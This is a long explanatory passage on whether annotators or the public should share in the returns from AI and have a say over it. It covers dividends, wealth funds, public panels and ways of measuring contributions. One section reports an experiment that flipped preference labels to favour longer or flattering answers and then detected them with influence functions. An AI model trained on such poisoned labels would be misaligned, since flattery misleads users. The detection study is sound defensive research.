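The strength of the objection depends on which of Coyne's roles annotators fill. If they apply the designers' views, a union has no special standing to change them. If they provide evidence of what is true or what their community believes, agreeing to slant their answers makes that evidence less reliable. Only annotators with authority to represent the public have a good claim to bargain over the content, but a union represents the workers, who may not be much like the public.

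## The case that the returns belong to the public

A union bargains for the people who rate answers, but far more people wrote the text a model is trained on, and most of them never had a contract with a developer. Under a royalty for feedback, an annotator who compared answers for six weeks would have a lasting claim, while a pharmacist who spent ten years answering strangers' questions online without pay would have none. Some people think this would be arbitrary and that the returns should go to the public as a whole.

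### From "everyone contributed" to "everyone is owed equally"

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's value comes from the writing and knowledge of people in general, who also bear the risks of AI.
2. Nobody can say how much each person contributed.
3. When many people create something together and nobody can separate their contributions, each deserves an equal share.
4. So everyone deserves an equal share of the returns, and people who gave feedback deserve no more than anyone else.

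In a bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, US Senator Bernie Sanders relies on the first premise, calling AI "a public resource that derives its economic value from humanity's collective intelligence". RadicalxChange argues that society bears AI's risks without sharing in the gains.

But almost every product draws on inherited knowledge. A blog post, *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, asks whether the personal computer and the spreadsheet should have come with wealth funds too, and answers that AI is different because it will take people's jobs. Those losses will be unequal, since a working translator may lose her income while a retired one keeps his pension.

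The second premise is mostly true of training text, but it is less true of feedback because a vendor usually knows who completed which tasks, even if nobody can trace how that work affected the model. Karya already divides its resale royalties by hours worked.

The third premise is the weakest. When nobody can measure how much each person contributed, an equal split is sensible, but only among the contributors. A newborn has contributed nothing to a model but would still receive a full share. An equal payment to everyone therefore needs another justification, such as common ownership. Alaska pays its residents equal dividends from a fund built on oil revenue, even though they didn't make the oil. But calling AI a public resource assumes the point in dispute. The public doesn't own most training text, and training on an article doesn't use it up as pumping uses up oil.

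Even if the public deserves a share, contributors could deserve something more for what their work added. The charge of arbitrariness is a good objection to paying only annotators, but it is much weaker if the public is paid too. Defenders of the public's claim can still reply that annotators were already paid a wage for their extra work, while the pharmacist got nothing.

### A fee on every word

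In *The AI Dividend*, a July 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, the computer scientist Barath Raghavan and the security expert Bruce Schneier proposed a national version of Alaska's scheme. Large companies would pay a fee, starting at $0.001, for each word their models generate, and a similar fee for images. The US Commerce Department would regularly divide the whole fund equally among residents. In return, the companies would get a licence to train on public data.

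Raghavan and Schneier defend the equal split on practical grounds. Working out who contributed to which words would be difficult and invasive, and paying people by volume would encourage them to produce "endless drivel". They expected the fee to bring in a couple of hundred dollars per person each year. A $200 dividend requires 200,000 generated words per resident.

The fee would have been far higher than the price of the text itself. In March 2023, about 750,000 words from ChatGPT's model cost $2 through OpenAI's service for programmers, and the fee on those words would have been $750. Customers would have generated far fewer words at that price, so the fund would probably have raised much less than expected. A fee set as a percentage of revenue would avoid this problem because it would fall when prices fall.

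The plan concerns public data such as web text. Annotators would receive the same dividend as everyone else, and nobody would gain a say over the models.

### A public trust for training data

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposed a public data trust, a national body that would control commercial developers' access to both web text and annotators' feedback. Its trustees would manage the data for the public and report regularly to the legislature. They would license the data for a royalty on model revenue, and could also require audits or restrict how people use a model.

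The royalty would go to funds for people affected by AI, rather than to everyone in equal shares. Artists, for example, could receive grants to continue their work, much as Canada has given its musicians money from a levy on cassettes and CDs. Chan and colleagues point out that programmers' feedback improves coding models that threaten to replace them, so a similar fund could support annotators who lose work.

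The trust's power depends on developers needing its data. Developers would find it hard to train a leading model without web text, but they commission feedback themselves and could buy it abroad. They can also use AI feedback. Chan and colleagues cite research in which adding AI feedback made a model more helpful and less harmful than human feedback alone did. A trust that controlled only feedback would therefore be in a weak bargaining position.

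### Half the shares, or 5%

Two proposals from 2026 would give the public shares in AI companies. Senator Sanders's bill would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI, including makers of AI chips. Each would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, leaving the government with half the company. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to a public fund for nothing, so every existing owner's stake would halve. The government would own half of each class of share, so it would have half the votes even where founders hold shares with extra voting rights.

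A seven-member commission would cast those votes and choose directors to promote worker welfare, public safety and other goals, even at the expense of profit. Half the votes would let it block a decision that needs a majority, but not pass one alone.

The senator's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. That would take about $350 billion a year, which the fund may not have. The bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the senator expects the money to come from company dividends, while acknowledging that many AI companies make no profit. Since the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would normally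 have to pay the other shareholders $350 billion as well. Even if it distributed all its profit, a company valued at 30 times its annual profit could pay out only about 3.3% of its market value each year.

Roll Call thought the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. In late August, the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) still described it as a proposal and noted that companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional.

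OpenAI's plan is much vaguer. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents ideas that the company calls "intentionally early and exploratory", including a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. The fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. OpenAI left policymakers and companies to decide where the money would come from.

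*OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (The Irish Times, July 2026) reported that OpenAI was in early talks with the US government about the proposal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also wants other AI companies to contribute 5%. The Fulcrum estimates that the stakes would be worth about $800 billion in total if the largest companies took part. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each American roughly $120 a year.

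| Design | Who pays | Who receives | Who controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dividend | Large AI companies, for each word or image | US residents, equally | Commerce Department runs the fund; no public say over models |
| Public data trust | Commercial developers, from model revenue | Funds for people whom AI affects | Trustees acting for the public |
| Senator Sanders's bill | Existing shareholders, whose stakes halve | People in the US, through payments and public services | Seven commissioners with half the votes |
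| OpenAI's fund | Undecided; Altman suggests 5% stakes | Every citizen | Undecided |

RadicalxChange discusses another design, partial common ownership, in which a developer would name a price for its own model, pay the public a yearly fee based on that price, and have to sell to anyone who offered it. With a 2% fee, a developer that valued its model at $10 billion would pay $200 million a year. If it named $2 billion instead, the fee would fall to $40 million, but a rival could buy the model at that price. RadicalxChange concedes that this design has a serious problem, because the highest bidder may be whoever would exploit the model most aggressively. It suggests that a public body should first decide which uses to permit.

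### Annotators abroad

A Kenyan who rates answers for an American developer would receive nothing from a dividend paid only to Americans. This is a difficulty for anyone who bases the public's claim on humanity's collective intelligence. If Senator Sanders's fund paid out $350 billion a year, splitting it equally among the world's roughly 8 billion people would give each person about $43, instead of giving each American $1,000.

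Readers of Schneier's blog made the same objection to the AI dividend. Raghavan and Schneier had already suggested in their essay that other countries could charge their own fees on AI used within their borders. Kenya's fund would then depend on how much AI Kenyans use, not on how many answers they rate. A country with many annotators and few paying customers would collect little.

Shares are even harder for other governments to obtain. The Institute for the Future of Work's *US politics is busy debating public AI ownership* (2026) argues that British workers pass on their know-how whenever they use AI tools at work, but that Britain can't copy the senator's tax because the companies are American. Treaties could share the money more widely, but governments would first have to agree on how to divide it.

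### A public that profits from AI

People who receive money from AI companies may become less willing to restrict them. If a new safety rule reduced the value of a $7 trillion fund by a tenth, a 5% annual payout would fall by $35 billion, or about $100 per American. Many people might accept that loss for a safer product, but a government that had to replace the $35 billion every year might resist the rule.

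Nathan Sanders and Schneier make this objection in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026). They say that Norway's public fund owns large stakes in oil companies and that the government's dependence on these companies has held back its climate policy. But Norway also earns money from producing oil, so the shareholdings may explain little. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* gives two counterexamples: Britain promoted electric cars despite its tax revenue from fossil fuels, and governments both tax cigarettes and tightly control them.

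Sanders and Schneier would rather tax data centres' energy use and have public institutions build competing models, as Switzerland did with Apertus. A tax would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it, because its revenue also grows with the industry. But share prices fall as soon as investors expect lower profits, whereas energy tax revenue falls only when data centres use less energy. A government that relied on the tax would therefore have less reason to fear a rule that might reduce profits in ten years.

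People also have reason to seek control of a large fund, because it would let them influence many companies at once. The Senate bill bars commissioners from owning shares in the AI companies it covers, and from working for those companies for five years after leaving the commission. No more than four of the seven commissioners may belong to one party. But the Senate majority leader would draw up the candidate lists for four seats, and the Speaker of the House would draw up the lists for the other three. A party that controlled both chambers and the presidency could therefore choose all seven commissioners, including sympathetic members of the other party, though it would have to consult its opponents about five of the lists.

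Other funds have stronger protection. The Hoover Institution describes a Canadian fund whose board, rather than elected officials, appoints its managers, and whose governing law can change only with broad agreement among the provinces and the federal government. The institution also notes that even Norway's well-run fund faces political disputes over which companies to exclude.

### Russia's share vouchers

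Giving each person their own shares would avoid a powerful central fund, but Russia's experience shows that the shares can end up with a few people. In the 1990s its government privatised state companies by giving citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares. According to RadicalxChange, well-placed buyers acquired the shares cheaply within weeks and gained more through corrupt auctions, which created an oligarchy. This account makes the process sound too quick, since the best-known auctions came in 1995, about three years after the first vouchers.

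Suppose a voucher will probably be worth $1,000 in ten years, but its holder can't pay this month's rent and the only buyer offers $50. Selling may be her best option. If millions of people do the same, a few buyers end up owning the companies, even though nobody forced anyone to sell. Very high inflation made waiting especially hard in Russia, so annotators with steady wages might find it easier to keep their claims.

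RadicalxChange therefore wants a collective body to hold the public's shares. Under the Senate bill, people would receive payments but have no shares to sell. This would protect them from selling too cheaply, but someone who urgently needed $1,000 couldn't cash in her stake.

### Paying both the public and contributors

Public and contributor claims can coexist, and RadicalxChange supports both. It bases the public's claim on society's exposure to AI's risks and contributors' claims on the unpaid use of their work. The argument for contributors applies poorly to annotators because they received a wage.

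A royalty for contributors would come partly out of the public's returns. Suppose a company has $1 billion in revenue, $600 million in costs and a public fund that owns half its shares. A 2% royalty on revenue would cost $20 million and cut the profit from $400 million to $380 million. The public's half would fall from $200 million to $190 million.

Under Senator Sanders's bill, a company that issued shares as pay would have to give the fund an equal number. The rule covers staff and other "service-provider compensation", which seems to include annotators. Suppose a company had 200 shares, half of them held by the fund. If it gave annotators 10 shares, it would owe the fund another 10. Annotators would then hold about 4.5% of the company and the fund would keep the public's 50%, while the other owners' stake would fall from 50% to about 45.5%. Private shareholders would therefore have a strong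 reason to oppose the grant.

Having a say in how a model behaves need not depend on who gets the money. A representative panel, for example, could guide a model's behaviour without owning any of the developer. A royalty is a term in a contract, so it could reach an annotator in Nairobi whom an American dividend would leave out.

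## Whether giving feedback earns a say over the model

A claim to influence needs a different defence from a claim to money. A developer can divide a royalty among a thousand annotators without changing anyone else's experience of the model, but a decision about how the model normally behaves affects every user, including millions who have never rated an answer. Anyone who thinks contributors should have a say must therefore explain why contributors may decide for other people. Having done valuable work isn't enough to justify that kind of power, which jurors, for example, hold without having produced anything.

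### One disputed answer, three roles

Coyne gives the example of an annotator choosing between two answers to the question of who won the 2020 US presidential election. One answer says that Joe Biden won, and the other declines to take a position on a political controversy. How much the annotator's preference should count, and for how long, depends on which of the three roles Coyne describes she has.

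Under **extension**, a person who gives feedback only applies the designers' views, so she has no say over the model, now or later. OpenAI's researchers worked this way in 2022. They wrote that they were aligning a model to "our preferences", and they counted it against applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If the designers decide next year that the model should decline to answer, they can discard her judgement, and she has no more reason to complain than an interpreter whose client changes his mind.

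If feedback is treated as evidence, a model's designers would be irrational to ignore an election lawyer's feedback, but only to the extent that she is likely to be right. Who won an election is a matter of fact, and her judgement on it is worth more than a random person's. Whether most people would find a model's refusal to answer evasive is a fact about the community, and there she is like one respondent in a poll. Neither kind of evidence gives her a continuing say over the model. A witness can expect the court to consider her testimony, but she doesn't choose the sentence. At most, the lawyer could object if the developer misreported what she had told it.

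Coyne treats whether a model should say who won an election as a matter of authority. This means the choice of the person giving feedback carries weight even if the developer thinks it is mistaken. He thinks the public should decide because, although there is a fact about who won, a model's refusal to state it raises questions of democratic legitimacy. A public panel could perhaps decide that the model should decline to answer, but it couldn't change who won. Coyne leaves matters of style, such as whether a model sounds excited or neutral, mostly to the developer, which owns the model and has a reputation to protect.

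A lone annotator has no authority just because she is an annotator. Coyne sets two conditions: she must belong to a group that is random or representative of the population, and the developer must have agreed to defer to that group. He compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". He does not discuss lasting claims, but his conditions imply that annotators do not earn them by giving feedback, because neither condition depends on how much work anyone did. A panel member uses her power when she ranks answers, but she has it because she represents other people, and it passes to the next panel when her term ends.

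Annotators' discretion arguably gives them power over the model already, whatever their official role, but it is at least as good a reason to supervise them as to give them a permanent vote. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) compares annotators to judges, because they have to apply abstract principles that are often ambiguous or in conflict. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) points to findings that in a substantial part of preference data the principles conflict or don't favour either answer. In those cases the annotator's own view decides. The comparison with judges supports supervision, since judges are appointed, give reasons and can be overruled on appeal.

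### Whether paid workforces represent anyone

The workforces developers have described fall well short of Coyne's conditions. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed the public documentation of six model families. In 2022 OpenAI used about 40 contractors, 53% of them in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. Three-quarters were under 35, and about 90% had a degree. Anthropic's early annotators all lived in the United States, and more than 70% had a degree, though Anthropic did not select them for agreeing with its researchers. For recent models, Chalkidis found no information about who the annotators were.

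Even a random group of 40 would be too small to settle a close question. If the public were evenly divided over the election answer, the group's result would typically fall within about 15 percentage points of 50%. With 1,000 people, the margin would be about three points.

A developer could try to correct the mix with jury learning, a method Coyne describes, which models each annotator's judgements separately and lets the developer choose which groups decide and in what proportions. Even with an unrepresentative workforce, the developer could then simulate a jury with the right ages and nationalities. But the developer would still choose the jury, and the simulated jurors would never have discussed the question.

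Paid workforces also fail the second condition. Chalkidis concludes that developers most likely choose the objectives themselves, and a group selected for agreeing with a developer can't serve as an independent check on it. Coyne warns that a company might advertise its annotators' independence while keeping control, and so appear to share responsibility for harm when that responsibility is still its own.

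People can be paid for feedback and still have a say over the model. A developer could recruit people at random, pay them as courts pay jurors, and promise to follow their decisions on a published list of questions. They would then have authority over those questions as panel members, not as workers. Some philosophers doubt that better recruitment would be enough. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, a summary by the research group MINT of a paper by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, reports their view that crowdsourcing and RLHF both lack political legitimacy where reasonable people disagree about morality.

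Authority that comes from representing the public should expire when the public changes its mind. If a panel votes 60 to 40 in 2026 that a model should name the winner of the 2020 US presidential election, and a new panel votes 55 to 45 in 2029 that it should decline, the first panel's members have no better claim to decide than anyone else. The developer would also need new comparisons, because models trained on the old ones would still learn to name the winner. The factual judgement that Biden won, however, doesn't depend on either vote.

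A fixed term for decisions is more practical than letting them lapse with every shift in the polls, which would make a model erratic. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Democratic AI is Possible* that a decision could bind a developer for two years, or until a model passes a particular test.

### A military customer

A contributor might still care about the model after losing any authority over it. Suppose a nurse spends a month teaching a model to stay calm and persuasive with frightened patients, and the developer then sells it to an army, which uses it in interrogations. The nurse was paid in full and represents nobody, but she has helped, in a small way, with something she thinks is wrong. She also agreed to the work believing it was for something else.

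Her complaint doesn't depend on which of Coyne's roles she had. Someone who only applied the designers' instructions can also regret what she helped build, like the Outlier worker who regretted contributing to warfare.

The closest developed proposal covers the people a system affects, not those who trained it. *AI Has No Rights* (Hodel and Kotut, 2025) proposes that operators state each system's purpose and obtain informed approval from stakeholders before it affects them. Users and others could then report a system they had not approved, or one whose effects differed from those they had approved. If contributors counted as stakeholders, the nurse could file such a report.

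There are several reasons not to let her block the sale. Most suppliers lose control of what they sell. A steelmaker, for example, usually can't stop a customer from building tanks. Her comparisons may have had no detectable effect on the interrogations. Another nurse who did the same work may support the army. In a democracy, voters and legislators have a better claim than annotators to decide what the army may buy.

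A developer could still tell annotators in advance which kinds of customer it intends to supply, and let them refuse the work without losing other tasks. If it promised that the model would be used only in medicine, annotators should be able to enforce the promise. These rights would protect their consciences without giving them power over everyone else, though refusing would be much easier for a nurse with a hospital job than for someone who depends on annotation for income.

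### People who never rated an answer

The prisoner has the most at stake in the interrogation but gave no feedback. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, philosophers at Google, offer a reason to count such people. Gabriel argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that the central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than the "true" ones. In *A Matter of Principle* (2025), he and Keeling object to two common goals for AI: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that these goals give too little guidance and don't take seriously the need to justify an AI system to the people it affects. They would instead align AI with principles that come from a fair process.

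On this view, contributors have a claim to be considered, but so do many others, such as voters who ask the model about an election and the people affected by those voters' decisions. A process that gave a vote only to those who had rated answers would exclude most of these people.

We can count everyone without giving everyone equal weight. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, argues that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. But it is hard to decide what makes a claim strong. The prisoner's claim is far stronger than the nurse's if strength depends on what each stands to lose, but weaker if it depends on the work each put in. Work seems a good basis for dividing money, but a poor one for deciding how a model may treat a third person.

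### Votes, vetoes and withdrawn labels

Contributors could hold three kinds of control, and each has a different weakness.

If people who give feedback get **a vote**, someone has to decide how to count it. Suppose 100 full-time annotators each make 20,000 comparisons, while a million users each click once. The annotators would have two-thirds of the votes if each comparison counted as one, but about 0.01% if each person had one. Neither result reflects whom the model affects. Voting could also attract people who want to manipulate the outcome, and a large, divided electorate would bring the costs of shared decisions that Hansmann described.

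The Collective Intelligence Project proposes a council of experts and members of the public, with changing membership, which might hold a seat on the company's board. Its decisions "may or may not be binding". Some annotators could sit on it, and they would know better than most members how the instructions work in practice. In the same proposal, the Project warns that employees with a lot of money at stake can't necessarily be relied on to act in the public interest. The same concern would apply to annotators with a valuable royalty.

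**A veto** for each contributor would be much too strong. If 1,000 contributors each had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a new use, the chance that nobody objected would be about 1 in 23,000. A collective veto over a short list of uses is more workable. The Collective Intelligence Project suggests a "golden share", which would let an outside organisation stop the company from violating its mission in specified ways. A golden share could block a sale to an army if the company's mission ruled it out. It would be less useful for the election question, which has no neutral position to preserve because declining to answer is one of the two disputed options.

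**Withdrawal** sounds the most modest, since each person would control only her own labels. But deleting them from a database does nothing to a model that has already learned from them. To be sure of removing their influence, the developer would have to:

1. Delete her comparisons and redo any group rankings that included them.
2. Train a new reward model on what is left.
3. Return to a copy of the language model from before the reinforcement learning, and repeat that training.
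4. Repeat every later stage, and replace the copies that customers already have.

Direct preference optimisation avoids only the second step. If the developer had also used the model's answers to train a newer model, it would have to retrain that model too. The developer would also need a record of who gave each label, which is a risk to contributors' privacy.

All this work would usually change very little. If 88 of 100 annotators preferred the answer that named Biden, a reward model that matched their choices exactly would score it 1.99 higher than the refusal. If one of the 88 withdrew, the gap would fall to 1.98.

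Mass withdrawal would change the model, but probably not in the way people wanted. If 80 of the 88 withdrew, only 8 of the remaining 20 labels would favour naming the winner, so the model would learn to decline. People who withdraw leave the decision to those who stay. In the military case, the annotators most opposed to violence would remove their own cautious judgements, and the army could still buy the model, which might now be less cautious.

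A more realistic right would apply only to future training. Annotators could withdraw their labels up to a published date before each training run, and the developer would leave those labels out.

### What developers have asked the public

Several experiments have asked the public rather than the workforce. Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale for judging how much power such a process transfers. It looks like this when applied to the election question:

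| Level | Who decides whether the model names the winner |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer alone |
| 1 | The developer, after hearing a panel's recommendation |
| 2 | A panel writes the rule, but the developer can change or veto it by a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | A panel, and the developer has no veto |
| 4 | A panel, which has to meet whenever a certain event occurs, such as a new release |
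| 5 | Public bodies, which also decide when and how to hold panels |

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to write principles for a chatbot. The two organizations used constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles called a constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers.

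For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI. Participants could submit their own proposals and voted on one another's. The researchers cut the 1,127 submitted statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and proposals that training on principles couldn't deliver, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

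The researchers then sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and scored each statement *s* by multiplying the groups' estimated levels of agreement:

$$\text{score}(s) = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group A}, s) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group B}, s)$$

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to be included. One that 86% of each group supported would score 0.74 and pass. One with 95% support in group A and 50% in group B would score only 0.475, even though 80% of participants would support it if group A were twice as large. A simple majority was therefore not enough, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The rule protected a minority large enough to form its own group, but not a smaller one spread across both groups.

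About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. Anthropic trained a separate research model on each. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested and did about as well at language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, and the other declined to answer. Yet the public's model more often declined to give political opinions. The election question is both factual and political, so it is hard to predict how that model would have responded.

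Participants learned that their answers would produce rules for training a chatbot, but they had no power over Anthropic's products. According to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic used one of the public's clauses to train a deployed model. That fits level 1. Nobody asked the participants which principle should win when two conflicted, so that important decision was left to the model. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* makes the same criticism of projects that answered OpenAI's call for democratic input. Annotators who compare actual answers have to resolve such conflicts, which is one advantage over writing general principles.

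In OpenAI's next experiment, *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 requests, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found that people agreed with a model applying the document about 80% of the time. Much of the disagreement was about political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

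OpenAI staff then decided which of the resulting proposals to adopt, defer or reject, and did not check the final proposals with participants. So the company made the final decision on political content, where Coyne thinks the public's decision should be binding. It had a reason for caution, because participants judged each request separately and weren't asked about wider risks, such as large-scale political manipulation. But a better-informed panel could have considered those risks too.

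The Collective Intelligence Project has since worked on a larger scale. Its *Democracy and AI* (2025) reports six rounds of discussion that year, with more than 10,000 participants in over 70 countries. In a separate process, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives produced 107 criteria for judging political bias in AI, with more than 70% agreement across the groups. Companies and governments have used the project's findings but were not required to.

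Anthropic did not put its next constitution to a public vote. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic staff and several Claude models as authors and thanks external reviewers. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a commentary in the California Law Review, points out that the new constitution ranks Anthropic above the businesses and individuals who use the model. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still described collective alignment as a way to gather public feedback.

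The Collective Intelligence Project planned panels for 2026 that would question the same people repeatedly. The results could show when opinion had changed on matters like the election answer, but developers would still decide whether to change the model.

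## Whether contributions can be measured

Under Anthropic's 2021 memo, people would have received equity in proportion to what they contributed. This requires a developer to measure each person's contribution. Karya avoids the problem by counting hours, and Le Monde by giving a fixed percentage to the whole newsroom. Researchers have developed ways to calculate contributions from the model itself, but mostly for text and for data with correct answers, so their results only partly apply to alignment feedback.

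### Removing one person's feedback

The simplest method is to train the model again without one person's feedback and see how much worse it gets. Let *v*(*S*) be the value of a model trained on feedback from a group *S*. In practice this is usually its score on a test rather than an amount of money. If *N* is the group of all contributors, the leave-one-out value of person *i* is

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

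Suppose annotators A and B give identical feedback, which is worth 6 whether the developer has it from one of them or both. A third annotator, C, adds 2 whoever else takes part, so the feedback from all three is worth 8. Removing A leaves the total at 8, because the developer still has B's feedback. A's leave-one-out value is 0, and so is B's, while C's is 2. If the developer paid annotators by their leave-one-out values, it would pay a total of 2 for feedback worth 8.

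Leave-one-out overpays when inputs depend on each other. In the earlier example of a model that needs four inputs to earn its $100 million, it would pay the full $100 million for each of them.

### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value fixes both totals. It imagines the contributors arriving one at a time, records how much each adds on arrival, and averages the result over every possible order. In half of the orders A arrives before B and adds 6. In the other half A arrives after B and adds nothing. A's Shapley value is therefore 3, B's is also 3 and C's is 2, which makes 8. For *n* people, the formula is

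$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the people in *S* arrive before *i*. When *i* is A, the fraction is 1/3 for the empty group and 1/6 for the group containing only C. A adds 6 to each of these groups and nothing to any group containing B, so the sum is 6 × (1/3 + 1/6) = 3.

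According to *Data Banzhaf* (2022), the Shapley value is the only method that meets four conditions Shapley set out in 1953. People's shares add up to the total value. People who would add the same amount to every group get equal shares. Someone who would add nothing to any group gets nothing. If the developer adds together the scores from two tests, each person's share of the combined score is the sum of their shares for the two tests.

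In the $100 million example, each of the four inputs would get $25 million. But the formula doesn't determine what counts as one input. If the developer listed routine comparisons and expert rubrics separately, and the model needed both, there would be five inputs at $20 million each. The people who gave feedback would then receive $40 million in total, instead of $25 million, for the same work.

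Calculating the Shapley value exactly also takes an enormous amount of computation, because it requires the value of every possible group. The table is based on 40 annotators, about as many as OpenAI used in 2022.

| Method | What the developer compares | Models to train | Payments to A, B and C |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Leave-one-out | Everyone, with and without one person | 41 | 0, 0, 2 |
| Exact Shapley value | Every possible group, with and without one person | About 1.1 trillion | 3, 3, 2 |
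| Shapley value from 64 random orders | Groups that occur in those orders | About 2,500 | Roughly 3, 3, 2 |
| Influence function | A slight change in the weight of one label | 1, plus further calculation | Approximates leave-one-out |

If each model took an hour, the exact calculation would take about 125 million years on one machine. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed faster approximations, and others have followed. Many of these approximations use a random sample of the orders. With 64 orders, A's estimated value would typically be off by about 0.4, so A might get 3.4 and B 2.6 for identical feedback. Sampling more orders reduces the error, but halving it takes four times as much computing.

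### Registering twice

Now suppose A opens a second account and submits the same labels from both. The developer sees three identical contributors whose feedback is worth 6 in total, and the Shapley value of each is 2. A's income rises from 3 to 4 and B's falls from 3 to 2. With nine accounts, A would get 5.40 and B 0.60. The calculation still meets all four conditions, because it treats each account as a separate person.

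Leave-one-out gives A no reason to submit the same labels from a second account, since extra copies are worth nothing. If C did so, C's own income would fall from 2 to 0. But a rival could also reduce C's income to 0 by copying C's labels. Under the Shapley value, the rival would take 1 of C's 2.

The Banzhaf value, a compromise, averages what a person adds to every possible group, giving each group equal weight. When A registers twice, each account gets 1.5, so A still earns 3. But B still loses half of B's income, and the payments add up to 6.5 instead of 8. *Data Banzhaf* points out that a method whose payments don't add up to the total can still rank data by quality, but this fault is more serious when dividing a royalty. Having the vendor check its annotators' identities would protect B better than changing the formula.

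The example also makes redundant feedback look less useful than it is. B adds nothing by copying A's labels, but if B reached the same judgements independently, the developer has more reason to trust them. Suppose each annotator independently picks the better answer 70% of the time, and the developer follows the majority, tossing a coin to break ties. The result is right 70% of the time with one or two annotators and 78.4% of the time with three. If one of the three opens two extra accounts, she can outvote the other two every time, and accuracy falls back to 70%. False identities can make the model worse as well as taking money from honest annotators.

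### Tracing a reward model to single labels

Influence functions avoid most of the retraining. They estimate how a trained model would change if one label counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied them to the comparisons used to train a reward model. Their measure for a comparison *d* is

$$I(d) = -\,\nabla L_{\text{test}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_d$$

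Here ∇*ℓ<sub>d</sub>* describes how the comparison by itself would shift the reward model's parameters, and ∇*L*<sub>test</sub> describes which parameter changes would increase the model's errors on a test set. *H* describes how sharply the loss on all the training data rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. A positive result means the comparison makes the reward model worse on the test.

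Computing *H* is the hard part. The researchers adjusted only 42 million of the model's parameters, but *H* would still have had about 1.8 quadrillion entries, so they approximated it. For 100,000 comparisons, their method took 11.1 hours to prepare the data and about a minute and a half to compute the influences. An earlier approximation took 28.8 hours. Either is practical for a developer, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* had already extended the approach to models with 52 billion parameters in 2023, though for training text rather than feedback.

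To test how accurate the estimates were, Min and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had collected and reversed some of the labels. In one experiment they reversed about 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another about 4.2% to favour flattery or agreement with the user. When they compared a random reversed label with a random untouched one, the influence scores rated the reversed label as more harmful 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery. Guessing would achieve 50%, and the other statistical methods they tried managed about 60%.

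Human reviewers also checked the 100 labels in the original data that the method rated as most harmful. They judged 47 of them wrong, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. That makes the method useful for deciding which labels to check. It is a much less convincing basis for pay, because the reviewers thought 38 of the 100 suspect labels were correct and called the other 15 ties. A developer that docked pay for every label on the list would punish more good or defensible judgements than bad ones.

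Random errors would partly cancel out over a full-time annotator's thousands of labels, but systematic ones would not. An annotator who judges legal questions, where a good answer is often long, could look consistently harmful on a test of short answers. Min and colleagues also could not compare their estimates with exact influence values, which are infeasible to compute for a large language model. They warn that the errors may grow with model size.

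### A test for preferences

If annotators mark arithmetic, the developer can measure their contribution by how many more sums the model gets right. With preferences, someone has to decide what the model should prefer before anyone can measure who helped. Min and colleagues found that this choice matters a lot. When they replaced their test set with comparisons from a different dataset, the 80% figure for length fell to 62%.

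Whoever writes the test therefore largely decides who gets paid. The designers can reasonably write it for annotators who only apply the designers' views, a role Coyne calls "extension". This is much less reasonable for annotators who supply evidence about their community, because a test based on the designers' opinions would count honest disagreement as harm. If a representative panel has authority over a question, the developer has no independent standard for judging the panel's answers, and a member who voted with the minority is no less productive than the others.

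A preference label's value also depends on everyone else's labels, since one that confirms a clear majority adds little. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this dependence on context one of the distinctive properties of data in general. It makes basing a wage on a label's value awkward, because an annotator can't know what her work will be worth until the others have finished theirs.

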